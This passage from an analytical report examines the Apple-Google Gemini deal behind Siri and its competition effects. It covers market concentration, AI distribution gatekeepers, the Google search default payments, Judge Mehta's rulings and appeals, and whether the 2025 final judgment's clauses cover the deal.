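The figure of 10,000 also depends on counting all of Siri's work as Google's, but Apple runs four of its five models on its own chips. If *s* is the fraction of Siri's work credited to Google, the index by model supplier is (40 + 60*s*)² + (60 − 60*s*)². When *s* is one half, the index is 5,800. When *s* is one tenth, it is 5,032, which is lower than before the deal, because Google starts out smaller than Apple in this example and a small gain brings their shares closer together. The index rises above its pre-deal level only if Google does more than a third of the work. Apple has not published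 figures that would determine *s*.

Counting standalone chatbots changes the result again. Suppose their use is split roughly as website visits were in October, with 56% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 12% for Claude and 8% for one other company. The table shows the results if built-in assistants make up all, half or a tenth of total use. These three proportions are invented, and the last column again credits all of Siri's work to Google.

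| Built-in assistants' part of total use | Index by who controls the assistant | Index by model supplier after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,200 | 10,000 |
| Half | 2,760 | 4,680 |
| One tenth | 3,400 | 3,707 |

In the middle row, Google's share as model supplier rises from 32% to 62%. In the last row it rises from about 26% to 32%, and OpenAI remains much larger. Even in that row the index rises by 307 points, so if Google had bought Siri outright, the purchase would be presumed harmful under the 2023 guidelines. But Google has less power as a supplier that Apple can drop than it would have as Siri's owner.

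The right row depends on what people would do if they were dissatisfied with Siri. An iPhone owner who wants to know how a mortgage works can open ChatGPT instead, so for general questions the standalone chatbots belong in the market. Someone who wants the phone to find an attachment and send it to a colleague may have no alternative to Siri, which supports using the top row. A company that wants to play down Google's position will describe assistants as places to ask questions, while a critic will describe them as part of the phone, and each description is accurate for some of what assistants do.

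### The worry about a few gatekeepers

Musk's complaint is part of a broader concern about how AI products reach people. The owner of an operating system chooses which assistant comes with the device, which one opens with a button or spoken phrase, and what assistants are permitted to read and do. Apple and Google also run the main app stores, where people spent $117 billion and $49 billion respectively in 2025, according to figures MobiLoud collected.

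Some of these companies also own the other layers. Google has leading AI models, a cloud business, its own AI chips, an operating system, a browser and an app store. Microsoft has Windows, Edge, a cloud business and the Copilot assistant. Apple controls the iPhone from its chips to its app store, but needed Google's help with models. OpenAI and Anthropic make leading models but have no phone of their own. To reach phone users, they must go through Apple's or Google's app store or a browser, and Chrome and Safari together carry 86% of web traffic.

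Some months before the Gemini deal, *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan (2025) warned in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* that default integrations could make it "much harder for rivals like xAI to compete". She pointed out that ChatGPT's link to Siri gave it a prominent place on hundreds of millions of Apple devices, and that Google was building Gemini into Android. The article also described the App Store as a gateway through which visible apps gain a huge share of new users.

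Later events fit this prediction poorly. ChatGPT kept its place in Siri, but its share of website visits fell from 86.6% to 64.6% in the year to January 2026, while Grok's share of app use rose sharply, according to Apptopia. However, ChatGPT was a weak default in Siri, because users had to switch it on and Siri asked permission before passing on a question. The new Siri uses the models Google helped to build without asking users whether they want them, so the earlier case may be a poor guide to this one.

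Joux applied the same worry to the Gemini deal, arguing that it could look anticompetitive because adding the iPhone to Android and Samsung would put Gemini by default on almost every high-end smartphone outside China. This is close to right about who supplies the technology. Joux also argued that Gemini would gain a "super-avantage" over OpenAI and Anthropic by seeing the requests of all those phones' owners. That claim is much weaker, since Apple designed its system so that Google cannot read what people ask Siri.

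Joux also recalled that in 2012 Apple tried to replace Google Maps with a late and inferior app of its own and had to retreat. That is a fair warning that Google can be hard to drop once a phone relies on it. But Apple kept improving its app, which is still the iPhone's built-in map, so the episode also suggests that Apple can eventually do without Google if it will accept some bad years.

Kshirsagar's suggestion in January that a handful of firms might control a cheap and interchangeable product is probably the most defensible version of the concern. It could happen even if Google does not win. Very few companies can put an assistant in front of a billion people by changing a setting, and that would remain true even if their models were all equally good. Evidence from search, where defaults have proved hard to dislodge, gives the concern some support.

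### Products that grew without a default

ChatGPT's growth is the strongest evidence against the view that a few firms control the route to AI users. OpenAI had no device, browser or operating system of its own when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the product passed a billion active users in less than four years, as CTV News (2026) reported. People downloaded its app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025, more than any other app that year, according to Epoch AI. Almost all of them must have gone to an app store to get it, whatever assistant was already on their phone.

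Claude grew quickly in 2026, even though Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta all had assistants of their own by then. Its share of chatbot website visits rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported that 73.6% of its traffic came from people who went straight to the site and hardly any came from advertising. After six months, 45% of new users were still there, up from 25%. Claude apparently grew because people wanted the product, although many of them may be programmers and office workers at a computer, where a phone's default assistant matters least.

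Meta AI's success is more ambiguous. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) lists it with Claude among the fastest-growing AI apps in the US, and it has overtaken the Gemini app in the US even though Meta has no phone operating system. But Meta can promote its assistant to billions of people through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which it owns. Meta AI's rise shows that Apple and Google are not the only gatekeepers, which is somewhat encouraging for competition but offers little encouragement to start-ups.

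When Musk accused Apple in August 2025 of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, users of X, and Grok itself, replied that DeepSeek and Perplexity had both reached the top of its chart. Apple denied the accusation in a statement to news outlets, which Nolan quoted, saying that the store "is designed to be fair and free of bias". The two apps show that an outsider can reach number one, but staying there is harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had 3.3% of chatbot website visits by January 2026. A chart position reflects a burst of downloads, while a default continues to influence what the device's owner uses every day.

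Microsoft's experience shows that controlling a route to users does not guarantee that they will use a company's AI assistant. Microsoft makes the operating system on most of the world's personal computers, yet Copilot's mobile app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July 2026, according to Apptopia. Microsoft then merged the app with its business version. Microsoft has no default to rely on on phones, so the decline doesn't directly test the value of Windows, but it suggests that people will not follow a big company's assistant from one device to another out of habit.

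*Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, published by the Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, argues that generative AI gave Google serious competitors while the courts were still deciding what to do about its old monopoly. It quotes Judge Mehta as saying that no witness at the original search trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the later hearing on remedies put it "front and center".

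That is good evidence that a dominant position in search can quickly come under threat. It is weaker evidence about AI distribution, because Google has responded by using its search engine, browser and operating system to build a large AI audience. AI Mode reached its billion users inside Google Search, the product chatbots were expected to replace. Google can face more competition in search than it did five years ago and still have a better route to AI users than almost any other company.

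### Assistants that need access to the phone

Nearly all of this evidence comes from chatbots that answer questions. A chatbot needs little from a phone beyond an internet connection and a place to type, so an outsider with a better product can compete on fairly equal terms. But an assistant that finds a file, replies to a message and books a taxi needs to read data from other apps and operate them, and the owner of the operating system decides which assistants may do that.

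Apple and Google, which own the operating systems, have started with their own assistants. Siri AI can act in an iPhone's apps, and the Gemini app can operate other apps on Android. Google described that ability only for Android users. For Apple users, it reported only how many there were and how often those on Macs typed a request. If even Google, with 100 million users on iOS and a close partnership with Apple, cannot offer the same ability on an iPhone, a smaller company is unlikely to do better.

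Browsers offer a precedent. For years Apple required every iPhone browser to use WebKit, the software Safari uses to display pages, and outside the European Union it largely still does. Chrome on an iPhone is therefore mostly Google's design around Apple's engine. Chrome leads Safari on Macs but has only a quarter of iPhone traffic, which TechnologyChecker attributes to this rule and the effort of changing a default. The rule may matter less than the default, since few people know which engine their browser uses. Either way, Apple allowed rival browsers into its store, and Safari still gets most iPhone traffic. Rival assistants could similarly be available on the phone but unable to do what Siri does.

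AI companies that don't control a phone's software can still reach users in other ways. Their assistants can connect directly to a person's email, calendar or shopping accounts over the internet, or work on a computer, where Windows and macOS generally give software more freedom. Makers of popular apps may also welcome assistants that bring them customers. These routes have gatekeepers too, including Google, which runs Gmail and Chrome, the browser in which much of this work would take place. Some regulators have also begun ordering phone makers to give rivals more access.

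The growth of ChatGPT and Claude is a good guide to which companies can reach people with a chatbot, but a much poorer guide to which will be able to act on people's phones. If access to the phone becomes decisive, most of the added power on the iPhone will go to Apple, because Apple grants the permissions whichever company supplies the model. On Android, Google will both grant the permissions and supply the model. A rival such as OpenAI or SpaceXAI would then have to compete with Google's own assistant on Android and with an assistant that Google helped to build on the iPhone. This is the most plausible way Android and the Gemini deal could reinforce each other, and Musk's post did not mention it.

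## The search default payments and the monopoly ruling

Google has paid Apple to be the default search engine in Safari since long before the Gemini deal. In August 2024, Judge Mehta ruled that this contract and others like it broke the law. The search arrangement is the closest precedent for the Gemini deal, although in the newer deal Apple pays Google. The case also produced the fullest public record of how a default can protect a dominant company.

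### How a Safari search earns money for Apple

When an iPhone owner types "running shoes" into Safari's address bar, Safari sends the search to Google unless the owner has chosen another search engine. Google returns a page of links and, because the words suggest an interest in buying something, also shows advertisements from companies that have bid to appear alongside them. If the person clicks on an advertisement, the advertiser pays Google, and Google passes part of the money to Apple. Most searches, such as one for the height of a mountain, show no advertisements and earn neither company anything.

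Apple's share is 36%, according to 2023 trial testimony reported in TBPN Digest's *US v Google timeline* (2025). That share came to $20 billion in 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). If the 36% applied to all advertising revenue from Safari searches, those searches brought in about $56 billion that year, and Google kept about $36 billion.

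In return, Apple makes Google the only preset search engine in Safari. The first licence, which TBPN Digest dates to 2002, did not require this and let Apple offer other search engines too. In 2005 Google, worried that Yahoo might replace it, began sharing its advertising revenue with Apple in exchange for exclusivity. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be able to choose another default and still receive a share, but Google refused both times. The contract restricts only Apple, so iPhone owners can change their search engine.

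Google has similar contracts with other browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks. It paid Apple and these companies a total of $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times what it spent on everything else related to search.

### The two deals compared

| | Search arrangement | Gemini deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year | Apple pays Google, reportedly about $1 billion a year |
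| What the payer gets | Searches from Safari users, and the chance to show them advertisements | AI models, help with building Apple's own, and computing in Google's data centres |
| Brand the user sees | Google | Siri |
| What Google learns about users | What they search for and click on | Nothing it can read, on Apple's account |
| What the owner can change | The search engine | Apple has announced no way to change the models behind Siri |
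| Exclusivity | Google had to be the only default | Undisclosed; early reports suggested that Apple may use other suppliers |

The most obvious difference is who pays. Google pays for search defaults to gain access to users, whom its rivals then find harder to reach. In the Gemini deal, Apple pays Google for models it needs and could not build in time, which is an ordinary business purchase.

But the direction of payment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a supplier that wants a place in a popular product can either pay for it or charge less than its technology is worth. Anthropic reportedly asked Apple for $1.5 billion a year. If Google's models were worth that much to Apple, charging $1 billion would be equivalent to charging full price and paying Apple $500 million for the placement. There is no evidence that Google offered such a discount, and Anthropic may have asked for too much.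 Still, the same two companies negotiate the search and Gemini contracts, so outsiders cannot judge the price of one without knowing the terms of the other.

People have more freedom under the older arrangement, because a Safari user who dislikes Google can switch search engines and keep the rest of the browser.

For the legal comparison, what Google learns about users matters most, because the court's case against the search contracts depended heavily on data.

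### The reasoning of the liability ruling

The trial lasted ten weeks and included 48 live witnesses. Mehta followed the approach of *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), in which an appeals court held that Microsoft had protected its monopoly by closing off the best ways for rival browsers to reach users. The US Department of Justice, which won the case, set out his reasoning in its appeal brief. The department has an interest in presenting the ruling as sound, but it quotes the judge closely.

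Mehta first defined a market for general search engines. Google wanted the court to include specialised sites such as Expedia, where people search for flights and hotels, but Mehta excluded them because only a general search engine answers questions on every subject and sends people elsewhere on the web. He also found that the two kinds of site complement each other. He defined a second market for the text advertisements that look like ordinary search results.

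He then found that Google had monopoly power in both markets. Its share of US searches had grown from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, and it had almost 95% on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, the runner-up, had 6% overall and 1.3% on mobile. Newcomers faced enormous costs and a competitor with a famous brand that already controlled the main routes to users. In text advertising, Google had 88% of the market and could raise prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering what its rivals charged.

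None of that is illegal by itself, so the case depended on how Google had kept its position. Mehta held that the contracts were exclusive because they made Google the only preset search engine in the places where most people search. He rejected the argument that users' freedom to switch made the contracts harmless. Many people do not know their browser has a default search engine, and others have trouble finding the setting, particularly on a phone.

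On Android phones, Google achieved the same result through its app store. A manufacturer that wanted the Google Play Store, which is nearly essential on an Android phone, also had to install Chrome and put Google's search box on the home screen. Under separate agreements, Google paid manufacturers and mobile networks a share of revenue for not installing or promoting a rival search engine.

Together, the contracts covered about half of all US searches. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Mehta noted that Google's default position in its own browser left rivals even less of the market to compete for, though he did not treat that position as illegal.

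He next considered how Google benefited from user data. A search engine improves by recording what people type, which results they click, and whether they come straight back to try another. Google received nine times as many searches as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. More searches made Google's results better and its advertising more profitable, and it could spend the profits on the next round of contracts.

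Mehta also found that the contracts discouraged investment. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised money, built its own web index and could answer 60% of searches without outside help. But it had no efficient way to reach users, and it closed within four years. Investors came to regard search as a "no fly zone". The payments also gave Apple a reason not to launch its own search engine, although Mehta found that Apple had built the capacity to do so.

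Google then had to show that exclusivity benefited competition. It argued, among other things, that the contracts let browsers work as soon as people opened them, made browsers better and kept devices secure. Mehta found that the evidence did not support these justifications. For several of them, Google had not shown that the benefit required exclusivity. For example, a browser needs a search engine to work when it is first opened, but its maker doesn't have to promise to make Google the only default.

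Much of this reasoning does not apply to the Gemini deal. Google used Safari searches to improve its search engine, but Apple has designed Siri AI so that Google cannot learn from users' requests. The deal therefore lacks the cycle in which more use improves the product and a better product attracts more use.

The finding about Apple's own plans is more relevant. The search payments, worth billions of dollars a year, gave Apple a reason to stay out of search, and good Gemini models at a modest price could similarly weaken its reasons to build a leading AI model. The incentive is much smaller, because Apple would save money by building its own model if it could, whereas launching a search engine would have put its $20 billion at risk. Apple also says it is still developing its own models. Still, the liability ruling supports the worry that Google's deals keep a very capable competitor out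 of a market more than it supports anything Musk mentioned.

### How much difference a default makes

Google's large share on devices where it is the default could mean that people prefer it or that they never think about it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users and recorded their searches with browser software until two months after the first survey. At the start, 96% of the participants used Google for most of their searches. The economists then randomly assigned them to a control group or one of three treatments.

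People in the first treatment group simply had to choose a search engine and received help setting it up. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. This supports Google, because it suggests hardly any of its users were waiting for an easier way to leave.

The second group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose again with no payment. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and a third of those who switched then chose to keep Bing. That is about 19% of everyone who received the offer, compared with 1.2% in the first group. The main difference between the groups was two weeks' experience of Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed with it said it was better than they had expected.

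The third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for only two days, and 81% of Google users accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back. Of those who had switched, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. When the economists asked those who had stayed why, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, so many were close to indifferent between the two search engines. Even at $25, about a quarter of searches or users remained with Google.

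Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of the desktop market and simulate different policies. If everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and judged both search engines accurately, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, and Google would still have about three-quarters of the market. Asking Chrome users to choose a search engine when they install the browser would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but it would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year because many strongly prefer Google. The best policy they tested made Bing the default first and asked people to choose later. It cut Google's share by 15 points with almost no overall loss to users.

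The experiment has important limits. It covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were better educated and richer than the average American, and they take surveys for money, which may make them unusually responsive to a $10 offer. The economists had ties to both Google and its rival Microsoft. Three of the five had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft supplied data for part of the analysis.

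One result also challenges the court's reasoning about data. Using Bing's internal records, the economists estimated that access to Google's data on searches and clicks would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5% to only 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. If they are right, the contracts hurt Bing mainly by keeping people from trying it, and sharing data will help Bing little. A much smaller search engine could gain more, since Mehta found that even a little extra data can produce real improvements for a company that starts with almost none.

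The experiment suggests that a default has the most power when people know little about the alternatives. People know less about Bing than about ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users. Siri AI is therefore unlikely to keep many people from discovering ChatGPT, though it could easily keep them from trying a chatbot they have never heard of. Even people who know about ChatGPT may press the iPhone's side button out of habit and accept whatever answer Siri gives.

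### What the court ordered

In the *United States v. Google LLC* remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, Mehta (2025) granted some of the remedies the government had asked for but refused the most drastic ones.

| What the government wanted | Decision |
|---|---|
| An end to exclusive contracts | Granted |
| A ban on nearly all search-related payments to partners | Refused for now |
| A sale of Chrome | Refused |
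| A possible sale of Android after five years | Refused |
| Access for rivals to Google's search data | Granted in part |
| Google's search results and text advertisements for rivals to use | Granted in part, for five years |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused |

The ban on exclusive contracts applies to Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may no longer require a phone maker to install one of these products to get the Play Store, or make payment for one depend on the placement of another. It cannot pay for a placement for more than a year at a time or stop a partner from carrying a rival search engine, browser or AI product. Apple can therefore change Safari's default search engine every year, or use a different one for private browsing, and still receive money from Google for the rest. Mehta made these rules binding in the 2025 judgment,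 whose wording determines whether they apply to the Gemini deal.

Google kept Chrome and Android, the two products Musk named. Mehta wrote that a court needs strong evidence that illegal conduct caused a monopoly before it breaks up a company. The contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance, but so had good engineering and what he called "the industry's highest quality search engine". Chrome depends on Google for security, storage, account sign-in and much else, so a sale would probably have made it worse. He spent less time on Android because the government had never claimed that Google's ownership of it harmed competition in search.

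This part of the opinion weakens Musk's argument as a legal matter. Google broke the law through contracts with other companies, and Mehta found no illegal restraint in its ownership of a browser and an operating system. But about a fifth of US searches went through the default in Google's own Chrome browser, and Mehta accepted that this discouraged new competitors.

The data remedy is narrow. Qualifying rivals will receive one snapshot of information about Google's index, such as which web pages it contains and when Google last visited them, but not the pages themselves or Google's ranking methods. Google must also share, at least twice, some of its records of what people searched for and clicked on. While they build their own technology, rivals can buy search results from Google for up to 40% of their searches in the first year and a declining share after that. The remedies last six years,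 and a technical committee will help enforce them.

The government also wanted the data that Google uses to train the AI models in its search products. Mehta refused. He had seen little evidence that Google trains Gemini models on what its search users do, and he found that the Gemini app was not clearly more accurate than other chatbots.

### The part that AI played

Mehta saw generative AI as a threat to Google, which made him more cautious about harsh remedies. But he also thought Google might use its power in search to dominate AI, so he extended some of the remedies to AI products.

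His evidence that AI was threatening Google was suggestive but limited. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were turning to chatbots. But people were not yet using chatbots much for the shopping searches that earn Google its money. Google's AI-written summaries at the top of search results had also increased its US searches by 1.5% to 2%.

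Google was far behind in chatbots. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. Google's estimates from March 2025 put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI at more than 200 million, the Gemini app at 140 million and Grok at 75 million. Mehta called the field "highly competitive" and pointed out that newcomers had plenty of money and had signed their own distribution deals, including OpenAI's with Apple.

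Those figures were already becoming outdated when Musk wrote his post, and Google is now a much stronger AI company than Mehta described. ChatGPT is still ahead and Claude is growing quickly, so Mehta's view that the field was competitive has held up better than his view that Google was far behind.

Extending the remedies to AI was a precaution, since no court had found that Google monopolised AI. Google had proposed applying some of the contract restrictions to the Gemini app. Mehta also allowed AI companies, which could in principle include Musk's, to apply for the search data if they plan to compete with Google in search and meet privacy and security standards.

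### Why the payments continue

The remedies opinion lets Google keep paying Apple as long as Google does not demand exclusivity. Critics object that this changes little because no rival can afford to outbid Google.

Suppose Google earns $100 from advertisers on a set of Safari searches and pays Apple $36 of it. A rival with fewer advertisers might earn only $50 from the same searches, so it would have to give Apple 72% of its revenue to match Google's payment. If a third of users then switched back to Google, the rival would earn about $33. Even if it gave Apple all of that, Apple would receive less than the $36 it gets from Google.

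Mehta accepted that a ban on payments could open up the market and might even encourage Apple to enter it. He conceded that without a ban, Apple and others would have a reason to stay with Google "because it can pay more". But he refused to impose one, and gave two main reasons.

Mehta worried that the ban would hurt Google's partners and their customers. Cue had testified that losing the money "just lets [Apple] do less", and Mehta thought that Apple might develop fewer products. Phone makers might raise prices or invest less in the US, and small browser companies, some of which depend heavily on Google's money, could suffer badly. He was not certain that these things would happen, but he considered the risk large enough to justify refusing the ban.

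He also doubted that a ban would help competition, at least at first. Apple would probably keep Google as the default because its customers want it, as Cue testified. Google would then keep the same searches and have tens of billions of dollars more to spend on staying ahead.

This second reason is persuasive about the first year or two, but it doesn't explain why Google pays Apple $20 billion a year if Apple would choose Google for nothing. Part of the explanation must be Apple's bargaining power, since Apple could promote a rival or make Google harder to find. Another part may be that the money keeps Apple from building its own search engine, as Mehta found in 2024. A ban on the payments would remove that incentive, although Apple might need years to respond.

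AI made it easier for Judge Mehta not to ban the payments. In 2024, hardly anyone would invest in a new search engine. A year later, AI companies were raising hundreds of billions of dollars, and he hoped some of them could compete with Google for defaults. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. The Gemini deal is not encouraging, because Google won the first major contest after his opinion to supply technology for Apple's assistant. However, Google was selling its technology and is not known to have paid for the placement.

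Google's opponents in court have concentrated on the payments. The US Department of Justice argues that Mehta put his priorities in the wrong order. It reads the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. du Pont* (1961) as requiring judges to restore competition first and to consider harm to other businesses only when choosing between effective remedies. Mehta never decided whether his remedies would be effective without a ban on the payments. The department also warns that AI has created an opportunity for competition that may disappear while Google continues to spend its monopoly profits on defaults.

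Several outside groups agree. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) points out that the remedies opinion left in place the same payments that the liability ruling condemned. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* says that eight economists, lawyers and technologists also asked for a stronger remedy.

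The criticism of the payments seems stronger than Mehta's defence of them, at least in the long run. The experiment with Bing suggests that people need to try an alternative before they will choose it, and rivals are unlikely to get that chance while Google can always pay more for the default. But the experiment also supports some of his caution, because it found that forcing a different default on everyone would leave users worse off. A ban on the payments would not go that far, since Apple could still choose Google as its default.

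### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Google gave notice of its appeal on 16 January 2026, four days after it announced the Gemini deal with Apple. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) wrote for Google that people use its search engine "because they want to, not because they're forced to". Google also asked the court to pause some of the remedies during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states gave notice of theirs on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

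Google wants the appeals court to throw out the liability ruling and, with it, the remedies. In its opening brief in May, Google said the government was using antitrust law to punish a successful competitor (Perlman, *Google Urges DC Circ. To Nix DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). It made a similar argument in an October brief, writing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

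Google also argues that a contract cannot be exclusive if it lets the partner deal with rivals. The government replies that the *Microsoft* court called such contracts exclusive when they controlled the most efficient way to reach users. The government adds that having the best product does not entitle a monopolist to keep others from competing.

This dispute matters particularly for Apple. On the question of harmful conduct, Google is challenging only the ruling on its contracts with browser companies, not the one on its contracts with Android phone makers and mobile networks. Apple's is by far the most valuable of the browser contracts, according to the US Department of Justice.

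Google's appeal is difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. They decide questions of law afresh, which helps to explain why Google presents its case as one about legal rules. The government faces a similar obstacle in its own appeal because trial judges have wide discretion over remedies. It has to show that Mehta misunderstood the law when he refused to ban the payments, not just that he should have weighed the risks differently.

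The government and the states filed their joint brief against the payments in late July 2026 (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). State attorneys general filed another brief to explain their objections further (MLex, *US states argue Google Search antitrust remedies didn't go far enough*, 2026). They wrote that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

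The government has not appealed the decision to let Google keep Chrome. In September 2026, a federal judge in Virginia also refused to break up Google's advertising business, as Law360 reported in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

If the government wins, Mehta would probably have to reconsider the payments, and Apple could lose most or all of its $20 billion a year. The proposed ban covers payments from Google to its partners, so it would not directly stop Apple from paying Google for AI models. Without Google's payments, Apple would have less to lose by promoting another search engine or building its own, but it would also have less money to spend on replacing Google's models.

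Google and the government are also arguing in Mehta's court about how to carry out the existing remedies. Google complained that the government wanted measures beyond what the judge had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides asked the appeals court to prioritize the case and hear oral arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the hearing by 21 October, when the government filed the final version of its brief.

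## Whether the 2025 court judgment covers the Gemini deal

Judge Mehta signed the judgment on 5 December 2025. It restricts Google's contracts for search and some AI products, and it limits many of those contracts to one year. Five weeks later, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" on AI.

The one-year limit may not apply to the Gemini deal, the deal may consist of a series of shorter contracts, or Google may be breaking a court order. No court is known to have ruled on the question, and the contract is secret. The order is public, and the dispute over its wording is mainly about whether a Gemini model counts as a "product" under the order and whether Google gives Apple anything of value in return for Apple's use of the model.

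### The relevant clauses

The table restates in plain words the most relevant clauses of the US District Court for the District of Columbia's 35-page *Final Judgment* (2025).

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| III.K | Google may not make or keep an agreement that requires a partner to distribute, preinstall, display, use or license certain Google products in the US, or that makes something of value depend on this, unless the agreement ends within a year. The products include Google's search app, Chrome and any "Google GenAI Product". |
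| III.M | Google may reward Apple for making Google's search engine or AI product the default in an Apple feature such as Safari or Siri. It may not tie that reward to a default in another feature or on another device. The agreement must expire after a year and let Apple promote rivals. |
| IX.F | "Consideration" is anything of value, including money, favourable licence terms and technical support. |
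| IX.J | A "GenAI Product" is any software, service, feature or similar thing that uses generative AI and has, as one of its main functions, answering questions on a wide range of topics from public information. |
| IX.N | A "Google GenAI Product" is any GenAI Product that Google offers, such as the Gemini app. |
| IX.CC | A "Third-Party GenAI Product" is any GenAI Product that Google does not own. |

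Clause III.K is hard to reconcile with the Gemini deal because it applies to any partner and its one-year limit has no exception for contracts that work well. But the clause applies only in the United States, so Apple and Google could sign for one year there and five years elsewhere.

Clause III.M is only about Apple. If Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari on an iPhone, it may not make the payment conditional on Siri also using a Google AI product by default, or on another iPhone having the same default search engine. The rule applies to each handset separately, because the definitions count two iPhone 16 Pros as two devices. The clause covers the search default payments however long the Gemini deal lasts.

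Clause III.G also bars Google from rewarding a device maker for avoiding other companies' AI products, even under a short contract.

### Why the judge included AI

Google argued that AI deserved lighter rules than search because no court had found that Google had a monopoly in AI. Mehta rejected this argument in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment. He called part of Google's proposed wording a "semantic head fake". The wording would have stopped Google from requiring phone makers to take its search app or Chrome in order to get Google Maps, but Google could still have required them to take Gemini.

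Google's lawyers said Microsoft promoted its Copilot assistant in the same way. Mehta had seen no evidence of that and wrote that the remedies were meant to help others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors. He therefore applied the same rules to AI products as to search.

Mehta was more sympathetic to Google on what counts as an AI product. The government's definition covered anything that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos that have little to do with search. Google preferred several narrower terms that mostly described apps. Mehta kept the government's long list of software, services and features, but added Google's requirement that a main function of the product be answering questions on many topics. He included AI in the order because chatbots do some of the work of a search engine, and this requirement limits the AI products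 covered to those that do such work.

This compromise excludes some of what Google helped Apple build. Apple's image model is not a GenAI Product under the order because it makes and edits pictures. A model that can explain how mortgages work could be one, even if it is often used to find attachments in people's email.

### The argument for coverage

The definition of a GenAI Product includes any "software" or "service", not only apps that people can see, and the Gemini app is just one example of a Google product that qualifies. Google had asked for a definition based on "user-facing" applications, but Mehta found Google's proposed terms too narrow. If AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model that runs in Google's data centres, is a customised version of Gemini, Google is arguably offering a service that answers questions on almost any subject, even though the answers appear under Siri's name.

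The one-year limit is also broad. Google proposed applying it to "preload, placement, or assignment of an access point", which roughly means installing a product or giving it a prominent position. The version Mehta adopted also covers "use" and "license". Under the Gemini deal, Apple uses Google's technology and presumably has a licence for it, although it does not put a Gemini icon on anyone's home screen.

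Clause III.M names Siri and applies to AI products as well as search. Mehta explained that Apple, unlike Android phone makers, does not take Google's services as apps. Google's search engine reaches iPhone owners through Apple's own features, so a rule that covered only apps would miss the way Google has usually reached them.

The purpose of the one-year limit also fits the Gemini deal. Google wanted to sign longer contracts that partners could leave each year without a fee. Mehta refused because partners had tended to renew their search contracts without seriously considering anyone else. He reasoned that competitors know when to prepare a bid if a contract has a fixed end date. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from knowing when Apple must next choose a model supplier for Siri. Mehta's refusal also means that, if the limit applies, a yearly right to cancel would not make a multi-year Gemini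 contract legal.

Google could not avoid the judgment by having another part of Alphabet sign the contract. Mehta defined "Google" to include sister companies that oversee the relevant products, and gave Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, as an example.

### The argument against coverage

Google's best argument is that Apple pays Google. Clause III.K applies when an agreement requires a partner to use a Google product or makes something of value depend on its use. An ordinary licence does neither in the usual sense, because the customer pays for the right to use the product but does not have to use it.

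The definition of "Consideration" does not specify who must provide the thing of value, so a lawyer could argue that Apple's fee counts. But the definition's examples, such as sales support and hardware certification, are mostly things that Google gives its partners. The rule's history also suggests that it doesn't cover Apple's fee. The remedies opinion, as extracted in Picker's *Antitrust* (2025), a set of University of Chicago course materials, describes the one-year limit as a restriction on "revenue share payments", which Google makes to partners. On the day of the judgment, Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) described the limit as a rule about making Google's search engine or AI app the default.

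Counting the customer's own payment would also make it illegal for Google to sell a US university a three-year subscription to the Gemini chatbot, because the university would be paying on condition that it received a licence. Mehta gave no sign that he wanted to ban multi-year sales of this kind.

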